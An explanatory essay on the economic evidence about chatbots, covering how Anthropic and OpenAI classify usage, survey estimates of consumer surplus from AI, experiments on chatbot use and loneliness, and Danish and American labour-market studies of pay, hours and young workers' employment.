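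Anthropic separates delegation, which it calls automation, from joint work, which it calls augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task outright ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, develops the work with Claude or asks for feedback. On Claude's website and apps, augmentation made up 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, while most requests from other companies' software counted as automation.

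How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a single human prompt. The same user may therefore appear to delegate in one product and collaborate in the other.

### Why Claude's mix differs from ChatGPT's

Claude's users are unusual. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey work in computer and mathematical occupations. These occupations account for a similar share of Claude use but only 4% of American jobs. Only 12% of respondents are women, whereas most ChatGPT users with classifiable names have feminine names. Anthropic also sells mainly to people who want help with work, and programmers choose Claude for code, so the small share of ChatGPT use that involves programming is weak evidence of how much programmers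 use AI.

The companies also measure different things.

| | OpenAI's consumer data | Anthropic's Economic Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A message | A conversation |
| Products | ChatGPT's individual plans, without Codex | Claude chat, the office tool Cowork, Claude Code and requests from other software |
| Purpose of use | Work or not work | Work, personal or coursework |
| Way of working | Asking, doing or expressing | Automation or augmentation |

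Anthropic classed about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, or roughly 39% across the week. This isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's non-work share of 70% or more, because OpenAI counts homework as non-work while Anthropic counts it separately. If coursework made up a fifth of Claude conversations, Claude's non-work share by OpenAI's definition would be nearly 60%.

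The two companies also count different units. OpenAI counts messages, and Anthropic counts conversations. A programmer who exchanges 60 messages with a chatbot in one conversation adds 60 to OpenAI's count and one to Anthropic's, while a student who asks six questions in six separate chats adds six to both. Counting conversations therefore gives long sessions less weight, and the gap in coding between the two products would probably be larger if both companies counted messages.

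### What a transcript leaves out

Logs are very good evidence of demand. Anthropic's hourly data show that requests for recipes reach 2.3 times their average at 6 p.m., and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. No survey would measure these patterns as precisely. But the logs don't show how many of the people asking about taxes filed correct returns, or how many would have found the right answer on the tax authority's website.

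Transcripts sometimes contain a user's reaction, such as thanks, a complaint or a repeated question. But most people leave without reacting, and the transcript looks the same whether they were satisfied or gave up. Users may also give thanks for a wrong answer if they have no quick way to check it.

Anthropic tries to measure success directly. In January, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures based on Claude's answers to questions about each anonymized transcript, including whether Claude completed the task. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports a 66% success rate for tasks that need a college education. The company deserves credit for publishing a figure that low, but it may still be too high, because a model that gets a fact wrong in an answer will often get it wrong again when it grades that answer. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the model misses half of the 30 errors, the measured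 success rate is 85%.

PPC Land reports that experienced Claude users succeed about 10% more often than newer ones. They may have learned to use it better, but people who get poor results also tend to quit. If Claude succeeds 80% of the time for 50 new users and 50% of the time for another 50, the average is 65%. If 40 people in the less successful group then quit, the average among the remaining users is 75%, although nobody has improved.

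Anthropic's survey has the same problem. In it, 86% of respondents reported working faster and 69% reported better work, but Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied, which removed many of those who had tried Claude and found little use for it.

### Does ChatGPT create value through decision support?

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support". OpenAI goes further in its announcement of the study, stating that ChatGPT helps improve judgement and productivity. The study's data describe what users requested, not whether ChatGPT had these effects.

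The evidence for this conclusion is that about half of messages seek information or advice, and that this kind of use was growing. The researchers also matched work messages to O*NET activities, and "making decisions and solving problems" came first or second in every occupation with enough data. Deming, an economist who co-wrote the study, says the same seven activities dominate AI use in nearly every occupation. This is good evidence that people want help with decisions. However, the category ranks above teaching among teachers and above selling among salespeople, so it may partly be a catch-all for messages that fit nowhere else.

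The value of advice depends on how often it changes a decision and whether the change is for the better. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to repair or replace a boiler. Seventy would have made the same choice anyway, so they gain at most some time or reassurance. The other thirty change their minds, and twenty of them save $200 each while ten lose $150 each. The group gains $2,500. If ten had saved and twenty had lost those amounts, the group would be $1,000 worse off. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, because the gains and losses come after the conversation ends.

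OpenAI adds that asking is a "highly rated" category and concludes from this that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. The ratings come partly from a model that inferred users' satisfaction from their conversations, the measure on which human labellers barely agreed, and partly from users' direct feedback. Both sources measure satisfaction, not whether the advice was right.

The case that users benefit is stronger for writing. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten her own letter can compare the two versions and keep the better one, so she loses little more than time if the answer is bad. If she does this every week, she probably benefits. Decision support is likely to be valuable too, since many people have nobody knowledgeable to ask, but the study's data can't confirm it.

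OpenAI's staff have been more careful elsewhere. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) reports that Chin and Richmond did not measure whether the requests they studied led to higher productivity or work of comparable quality. They also could not tell whether AI had given people new kinds of tasks or only helped with existing ones.

### What outsiders can check

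Company staff wrote both bodies of work. Six of the seven people who wrote the ChatGPT study had OpenAI affiliations, and the seventh, Deming, is at Harvard. Both companies benefit if people believe chatbots are useful, and OpenAI also sells advertising, which makes personal use commercially attractive. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and some of the figures are unflattering, such as Anthropic's findings on failed tasks and uneven use between countries.

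Outsiders can check part of the method. Chatterji and colleagues offer their code on request, and a Harvard ethics board approved the study. Anyone can run the published instructions on WildChat, and the Thoughtful Technologist has run them on invented conversations. The aggregate figures in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) run to September 2026 and are free to download and reuse. OpenAI adds random noise to them to keep anyone from working out what a particular person wrote, and this affects figures for small groups most.

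Outsiders can't draw their own sample of ChatGPT or Claude conversations, read the messages assigned to a category, or measure how often the classifier mislabels real messages. There are good privacy reasons for these limits, but readers have to trust the companies on the most important steps.

Researchers outside the companies have collected conversations themselves. Karnam (2026) compares the company studies to satellite images, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets. Collections such as WildChat show individual conversations, but only from people willing to share them, and the Washington Post's results show how different those people can be. Anthropic's June report suggests a better approach, because it linked survey answers to logs without exposing individual conversations. An independent team with similar access could ask users a few weeks later whether they had followed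 the model's advice and how it had turned out.

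## What people say chatbots are worth to them

Chat logs show what people ask for but not how much they value the answers, so some economists ask users how much money they would want in exchange for giving up chatbots. The best-known estimate is that Americans gained about $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, on top of what they paid for it. That total depends on a user count from a survey, and most of it comes from a minority of users who refused large sums to give up the technology.

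### Why free products barely register in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year. A chatbot subscription adds to it, but a free answer doesn't. If a mother replaces her daughter's $40-an-hour algebra tutor with a free chatbot, spending on tutoring falls by $40 an hour, even if the daughter learns just as much.

GDP also leaves out much of the value of things people do pay for. If someone would pay $50 for a product that costs $20, GDP records the $20 and leaves out the other $30, which is called consumer surplus. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* describes GDP-B (B for benefits), a measure meant to include this surplus. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts may similarly miss gains in paid work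 that take the form of better quality or saved time.

### From refusals to a dollar value

The economists ask each user whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting tomorrow, in exchange for a single randomly chosen sum. The economists learn little from one answer, since a user who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. With many users, they can plot the share who refuse each sum as a demand curve. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* gives these results for American users.

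| Offer for one month | Share who would rather keep AI | Added to the mean since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.80 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.10 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.90 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.80 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.60 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.60 |

A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment they would take to give up every AI tool for a month. The median among users is just over $3, and 44% would accept $1.

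The mean is the area under the curve. Between $150 and $400, the share of users who refuse falls from 27.5% to 12.2%, averaging about 20%, so this stretch adds roughly 250 × 0.2 = $50 to the mean. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for every stretch, assuming that everyone would refuse $0. The amounts add up to about $98, the mean that Collis reports. About half of the mean comes from the part of the curve above $150, where at least 72% of users said they would take the money.

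### The $97 billion estimate

Collis multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months to get $97 billion a year. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), he and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson compare this with the main AI companies' American revenue of about $7 billion. On those figures, users received 93% of the combined gain.

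The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) puts the $97 billion at about 0.33% of American GDP, but points out that the two aren't directly comparable. The film and sound recording industry added $119 billion to GDP in 2024, but that figure measures production and leaves out any surplus to audiences.

The total is proportional to the number of users, so an error in that number changes the total by the same percentage. The figure of 82.3 million users is 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64, which matches the early survey results of Bick and colleagues. They later corrected their figure for August 2024 to 44.6%, while Microsoft's estimate for early 2025 was 26.3%. The table recalculates the total with these shares, and with the median value of $3.39 that the researchers later published.

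| Inputs | Users | Value per month | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collis's estimate | 82.3 million | $98 | $97 billion |
| Corrected survey share | 91.8 million | $98 | $108 billion |
| Microsoft's share | 54.1 million | $98 | $64 billion |
| Collis's count with the median | 82.3 million | $3.39 | $3.3 billion |

The second row probably overstates the effect of the correction because it assumes that the 9.5 million extra people value AI as much as the other users do, although many of them had told a survey that they had never heard of it. If they value it at $10 a month, they add about $1 billion a year instead of $11 billion. A broader definition of a user raises the number of users and should lower the average value per user, so both figures need to come from the same group of people.

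Replacing the mean with the median has a far larger effect, cutting the total by a factor of 29. The mean is the right number for calculating a total if the answers are accurate. If nine users value a product at $3 and a tenth at $950, the group's surplus is $977, while ten times the median would give only $30. But the $977 depends almost entirely on whether the tenth user's answer is accurate. The median, which in this survey was about the price of a cup of coffee, better reflects what chatbots are worth to a typical user.

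The date of the $98 figure is also unclear. Collis's slides attribute it to a survey at the end of 2024. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mean for July 2025, and a median of $0.52 from a small sample in December 2024. If the $98 comes from July 2025, the 2024 total combines an older user count with a 2025 valuation and is probably too high.

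### The 2026 update

In March 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the survey with 1,908 usable responses. The mean rose to $124.50 and the median to $11.48. Across 115.3 million users, the mean implies a yearly surplus of $172 billion, up from $116 billion for July 2025. The median implies about $16 billion, up from $4 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports $172 billion but gives the earlier figure as $112 billion. Nguyen's page now includes a July 2026 survey with an estimated surplus of $183 billion, 58% more than a year before.

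The growth figures are less reliable than they look. For July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an adoption rate of 48%, which their chart dates to February of that year. The rate had reached about 55% by August. With the August rate, the July 2025 surplus would be about $133 billion, and the increase to March 2026 would be about 29% instead of almost 50%. They acknowledge that the dates don't match precisely.

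Part of the rise in the mean may also come from a higher top offer in the second survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe offers of up to $500 in both surveys, but the highest offer in Collis's slides, which show the same $98 mean, is $400. If the first survey did stop at $400, raising the top offer to $500 could have increased the mean by as much as $12, because 12.2% of users refused $400. That would be nearly half of the $26.50 increase.

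The $500 ceiling can also make the estimate too low. In March 2026, 12% of respondents refused even $500. The calculation treats $500 as the limit for each of them, and they account for at least 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the $124.50 mean. If half of them would also refuse $1,000, the mean would be about $45 higher and the yearly total about $60 billion higher.

According to Nguyen, growth between March and July 2026 came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. This would be expected if later users use chatbots less. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of value in the March survey, where the median value was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

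### How far to trust the answers

These surveys asked hypothetical questions, so nobody had to give anything up. For Facebook, hypothetical answers seem to have been too low, although economists usually worry that people exaggerate in them. Collis reports that people who really stood to lose access asked for 3.5 times as much as people answering hypothetically. The same ratio would raise the $97 billion figure for AI to about $340 billion. One ratio from one product is weak evidence for that adjustment, but it does show that hypothetical answers aren't necessarily too high.

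Surveys could also have asked what users would pay to keep AI, which would very likely have produced smaller numbers. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for, and people tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that willingness to accept, the amount people would demand to give something up, is the right measure for tools they already use. I think it is a reasonable measure of loss but a poor forecast of what companies could charge.

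Far fewer people pay for AI than say it is worth paying for. In Collis's survey, 42% of users refused $20, a common monthly subscription price, to give up AI for a month. In March 2026 only 25.5% had a paid subscription, including those whose employer paid. The share of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide on paid plans, including business plans, rose from about 7% in February 2026 to about 8% in December. The stated values could still be accurate, because people can get much of that value from a free chatbot. Someone who values the free version at $50 a month and the paid version at $60 would gain only $10 of value by spending $20 on the upgrade. Subscribers' answers should also be lower by the amount of the fee, because they would save it by giving up AI. A subscriber who gets $50 of value for $20 should accept $30 to go without AI for a month.

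The question covers all AI tools at once, and the average respondent used 2.6 of them. Someone who would want $100 to go without any chatbot might give up ChatGPT alone for $2, since Gemini would do most of the same jobs. The $172 billion is therefore the value of having some chatbot, and it can't be divided among companies in proportion to their users. Asking about all AI tools together is better for judging net benefit, because respondents who imagine a month without AI have to compare it with using search engines, asking colleagues or doing the work themselves.

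The survey may understate the total value of AI. People might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month, since they can put off some tasks for a few weeks, and the user count leaves out everyone over 64. But nearly half of respondents used AI for work, so some of the value they stated may already appear in GDP as higher output. Adding the surplus to estimates of productivity gains would count that part twice.

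### Products people use but would rather did not exist

Research on social media raises a more basic objection, that the payment people ask for to give up a service does not always reflect how it affects their wellbeing. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. The users asked for substantial sums, yet those who left reported somewhat better wellbeing afterwards.

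Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found a second way the standard measure can fail when they studied more than 1,000 American college students for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. According to their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), students would pay an average of $55 to have TikTok for four weeks while others on campus kept using it. But the same users would pay $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included. The most common reason they gave for using a product they wished did not exist was fear of missing out.

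For 100 such students, the usual calculation gives a surplus of $5,500, yet together they would pay $2,400 to be rid of the product. That calculation assumes everyone else keeps using the product, so it counts the harm of being the only one left out as a benefit of the product. The AI surveys do the same, because they ask how much money people would want to give up their own access while everyone else keeps theirs.

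Unlike TikTok, which is duller if one's friends leave, a chatbot is just as useful for planning dinner if other people don't use one. A similar trap could still arise where people compete. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) looked for one in schools by asking about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI plan, worth $60, for their child.

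The parents had real money at stake. Each named the most they would pay for the plan, and the researchers then drew a random bonus. Parents whose price was above the bonus got the plan, and the others got the bonus. Parents gain nothing by exaggerating under these rules. If a mother values the plan at $25 but says $40, and the bonus is $30, she gets a plan worth $25 to her instead of $30 in cash.

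In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price parents would pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. Increasing that share from 20% to 80% raised the price by about $11, or more than 60%. The researchers also told some parents about a trial in which students did worse at maths once they lost access to AI. This made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but barely changed what they would pay. However, 57% of the informed parents preferred a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44% of the others.

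These results make a trap in schoolwork plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for TikTok. The question about a world without AI was hypothetical and had no price attached, and most parents who hadn't heard the warning did not want such a world. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that more than 70% of parents said AI would help in the short run, while 20% of those who supported a ban but allowed AI at home mentioned fear of their child falling behind. Job applications probably work similarly to schoolwork, but private uses such as recipes and translations mostly don't, and these make up much of what people ask ChatGPT.

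A trap could also form without rivalry between users. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* presents a theoretical model in which people move from human forums, such as the programming site Stack Overflow, to a chatbot. The forum becomes less useful as they leave, and in some cases everyone ends up worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. People surveyed at that point would still value the chatbot highly, because its best alternative would have become less useful.

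### Paying people to stop using chatbots

A direct way to test what chatbots are worth to people is to take them away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. The researchers offered participants $40 a week and randomly assigned them to stop using chatbots for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account for breaches. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

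The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. They also saw more people face to face and felt better supported. Only 7.7% mentioned asking relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from a chatbot, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Mood, wider wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. The researchers did not measure how much work participants got done, so the study can't rule out a loss of output.

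I would treat the loneliness result as suggestive. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found was a third of that size, which is hard to tell from chance in a sample like this (p = 0.028). Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. A quarter of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of those who stopped for two weeks, though reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar results. Two weeks after the experiment ended, there was still a gap in loneliness, of 0.16, among those who answered a follow-up survey.

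The study provides little evidence about the people who value chatbots most. Everyone in it had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, so it excluded anyone who would refuse $500 a month. It is also unclear whether going without AI for two weeks reduced people's later use. Those who did so reported using it less afterwards than the control group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

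This is weaker than the Facebook evidence because overall wellbeing didn't measurably improve. It does show a downside that users probably didn't have in mind when they named a price. For example, few people who ask a chatbot which washing machine to buy consider that they might have phoned their brother instead.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Headlines about chatbots and loneliness are often based on a four-week trial with 981 participants by researchers at MIT and OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT, including text and voice, and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions,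 but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

Only the first of these findings comes from random assignment. It compares one kind of chatbot with another, and because every participant used one, it doesn't show whether chatbots in general make people lonelier. The second finding is a correlation. People who were already lonely may simply chat more, heavy use could cause loneliness, or both could be true.

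Studies that follow people over time give slightly better evidence. 404 Media describes one that surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and linked higher chatbot use with greater loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who engaged more intensely with companion chatbots later reported lower wellbeing, but that spending less time with people in person accounted for only a small part of the link. Neither study assigned chatbot use at random, so a bad year could have led people both to use chatbots more and to feel worse.

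Newer trials assign use at random, and most have found little effect either way. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either using a companion chatbot or playing word games, and the two groups' social lives and relationships did not differ significantly overall.

A much larger British experiment is more directly relevant to interpreting the values people state. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, while 1,506 others talked to it once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more distant. Four weeks of conversation had no discernible benefit for psychological and social health. The friendlier versions were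 initially 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Over the same weeks, people using the friendlier versions became sadder about conversations ending and more eager to seek out AI company in future.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" becoming separate from "liking". Someone in that state might well ask for more money to give up a chatbot she enjoys less than she used to, which a survey would record as a rise in its value to her. The problem probably matters less for people who mainly want practical help, because companionship is a small part of ordinary chatbot use and participants rated the friendlier versions no more helpful than the distant ones.

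Some studies find that chatbots help lonely people. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* summarises experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as contact with a person. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with a chatbot designed to support wellbeing became less lonely faster than a control group, but the difference was very small, about 0.03 on a standardised scale. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, compared a supportive chatbot with texting a randomly chosen stranger. According to 404 Media, only texting the stranger made a significant difference. The study's participants were new college students with other people close at hand, whereas someone who is housebound or awake at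 three in the morning may have nobody to text.

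## Danish workers: use, pay and hours

Surveys about the benefits of chatbots rely on people's own answers, but researchers can use official records of pay and working hours to check whether people who use chatbots at work end up earning more or working less. Humlum and Vestergaard did this for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), using records up to June 2024. A new version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), extends the records to December 2024. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working hours, but the records show almost no change in their pay or hours.

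### Matching survey answers to official records

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up some of the work, including accountants, teachers, office clerks, programmers and customer support staff. They picked workplaces at random within each occupation and invited the workers in that occupation through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. They sent 115,000 invitations in late 2023 and another 115,000 a year later. About 25,000 people at some 7,000 workplaces completed each survey.

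More than three-quarters of those invited did not take part, and people who like AI may have been keener to reply. To test for this, the researchers offered randomly chosen groups prizes ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The groups offered larger prizes used chatbots at work about as much as the others, which suggests willingness to answer had little to do with use. But the largest prize raised the response rate by only three or four percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about people who would not answer for any prize.

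Each answer could then be matched to the Danish tax authorities' monthly records of the person's earnings, hours and occupation. These records are stronger evidence than self-reports because workers who are enthusiastic about chatbots may exaggerate the benefits, but this doesn't affect their recorded salaries. The records also start before ChatGPT's launch and continue if a worker changes employer. Chatbot use is still self-reported, though, and recorded hours probably don't show when a salaried employee goes home early.

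Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and most workers in the study negotiate their pay every year. A productivity gain could therefore have reached their pay within two years. Teachers are the main exception, because central agreements set most of their pay.

### What employers' encouragement changed

By late 2024, 43% of the workers had an employer that encouraged them to use chatbots, and about 6% had one that banned chatbots. In the 2025 version, 83% of workers with encouragement had used a chatbot for work, compared with 47% of those without it. Workers with encouragement were also more likely to use one daily (21% versus 8%), and the gap between men's and women's use was smaller among them (5 percentage points versus 12).

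The 2026 version separates encouragement from other steps that employers take. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work if their employer did not encourage it, supply a chatbot or offer training. The share was 76% if the employer only encouraged it, and 93% if the employer did all three.

Encouragement may not have caused the whole difference, because managers whose staff already use chatbots are probably more likely to endorse them. Firms that encouraged use were also somewhat younger and more productive. But a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, which suggests that many otherwise similar employers made different choices.

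### Time saved and work added

The 3% estimate comes from two multiple-choice questions about how often people use chatbots and how much time they save on days they use them. Humlum and Vestergaard assigned a value to each answer, such as 37.5 minutes for "15 to 60 minutes". Someone who uses a chatbot once a week and saves 37.5 minutes that day saves an average of 7.5 minutes per working day, or 1.6% of an eight-hour day. The average user saved 3.0% of their working time, about 14 minutes a day. Marketing staff saved 6.1% and teachers 0.7%.

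About 85% of the users who saved time spent some of it on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. In workplaces that took none of the three steps, 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, and the share was about twice as high where employers promoted chatbots. More than a third of the new AI-related work consisted of checking chatbot output or making sure that people used chatbots properly.

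Some of the new work fell on people who did not use chatbots. About 10% of the teachers who had never used one reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use. The average time saved by users does not account for this extra work.

### Pay before and after ChatGPT's launch

Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar people in the same occupation who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage them to. Users earned about 9% more than this group if their employer encouraged use and 4% more if it did not. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out.

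The researchers therefore measured how much each gap changed after the launch, so a group of users whose pay stayed 9% ahead would show no effect. In the 1980s, people who used a computer at work earned more, and some economists credited the computer without allowing for earlier pay gaps. DiNardo and Pischke later showed that people who used pencils at work also earned more.

Between the launch and December 2024 the gaps hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction, and they found no detectable change in hourly wages or hours. Daily users, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and people who had adopted chatbots by 2023 did no better. No occupation showed a significant effect, although estimates for single occupations are much less precise. The 2025 version of the paper, which covered a shorter period, had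 ruled out effects above 1%.

Workers who choose to use a chatbot might have been about to get a raise or a setback anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared all workers whose employers encouraged use with all workers whose employers did not, whether or not they used a chatbot. The pay of the two groups did not diverge either. However, this comparison is less sensitive to effects on pay. Encouragement raised use by 36 percentage points, so if using a chatbot raised pay by 3%, encouragement would raise average pay by only about 1.1%.

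Neither comparison can detect an effect that is the same for everyone. If chatbots had lowered pay by 2% for all accountants, the gap between users and non-users would not have changed. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, because the 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all Danish working hours, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

By December 2024, users had moved into new occupations more than non-users had, by an amount equal to about 4% of a full-time job per person. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots can't be credited with the whole 12 points, because people often change occupation for better pay. Changing occupation may also lead people to use chatbots, since someone new to a job has more reason to ask for help.

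### Why flat pay can hide a benefit

Time savings can benefit employers, customers or workers without raising anyone's pay. Suppose 100 office clerks each save 3% of their time, which adds up to the work of three people. Their employer could handle more cases and keep the profit, or charge customers less. The clerks could take more care over each letter or work at a gentler pace. The employer could also leave three posts unfilled when people retire.

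Workers may accept unchanged pay if their job becomes easier or more interesting, and the survey gives some support to this. About 53% of users said chatbots improved the quality of their work, and 20% said they enjoyed their job more. The researchers couldn't test whether firms gained, because their data on company finances end in 2022.

The share of a productivity gain that reaches workers' pay is called the pass-through. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated it by asking workers how much chatbots had changed their earnings and comparing the answers with the time they said they saved. The pass-through was only 3% to 7%, so someone who saves 3% of her hours would get a raise of 0.1% to 0.2%. Tech.co's *Study: AI Chatbots Have "No Significant Impact" on Hours or Pay* mistakenly presented the pass-through as an increase of 3% to 7%.

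The pass-through estimate relies on workers' own reports of both their time savings and their raises, and the researchers advised caution about it. The official records support only the weaker conclusion that up to two-thirds of the gain could have reached users, if they really saved 3% of their hours and their pay rose by at most 2%. The records are inconsistent with full pass-through, especially for marketing staff and programmers, who saved about 7% of their hours where employers encouraged use.

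Workers usually receive only a small share of productivity gains as pay. The 2025 paper cites a Swedish study in which workers received 26% of productivity gains specific to them and 10% of gains specific to their firm. Other estimates for firms range from 5% to 15%. A chatbot could therefore make a firm noticeably more productive while raising its employees' pay only slightly. Workers may also have overestimated the time they saved, in which case there were smaller gains to share.

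### Larger gains in a call centre

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found a much larger effect among customer support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and inexperienced agents gained the most. The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting.

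A call-centre agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour spends about 13% less time on each. If a similar tool cut the time spent on a quarter of someone's work by the same proportion, it would save just over 3% of their hours, which is the Danish average. This is only an illustration, but it fits how the Danes used chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the typical user used one only every third or fourth day, for 5% to 6% of their working hours on those days. Danish customer support staff who used chatbots reported saving 3.0% of their hours, so even people in the same kind of job do not necessarily save as much time as the call-centre agents.

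The call-centre employer had also built the tool into the job, whereas many Danes used a general chatbot on their own initiative. The two studies also measured different things. The call-centre agents resolved more issues per hour, so their employer got more output from the same hours, but that doesn't imply that the agents earned more. The call-centre study is better evidence of what a well-chosen tool can do, and the Danish study is better evidence of what typical workers were getting from AI by 2024.

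### Fewer young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for effects on jobs in records from the American payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups, mainly by "exposure", a rating by the AI model GPT-4 of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks.

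From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not lose more of those they had, and base pay changed little. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, and *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in more exposed American occupations.

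Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from the Anthropic Economic Index to sort occupations by how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over to Claude, and there was no such pattern in occupations where users mainly work with it. This supports the idea that AI is replacing junior staff, because there is no obvious reason why a general downturn in office jobs would affect the two groups differently.

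The gap has grown by less than the headlines suggest. In a simple comparison, it rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI exposure, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in every occupation in the least exposed group. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. That adjustment may go too far, since AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that formal education teaches.

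The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services. In other industries, some of the young people ADP's clients did not hire may have found jobs at other firms.

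### Whether adopting firms caused the decline

The payroll study compares occupations because ADP's anonymous data don't show which employers use AI, while the Danish study can compare employers within the same occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers had also fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, including programming and marketing, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Even if all the workplaces that encouraged chatbots had cut young workers' share of jobs by a third of a percentage point, the most the estimates allow, this would explain only about 0.14 points of a national fall of about 0.6 points.

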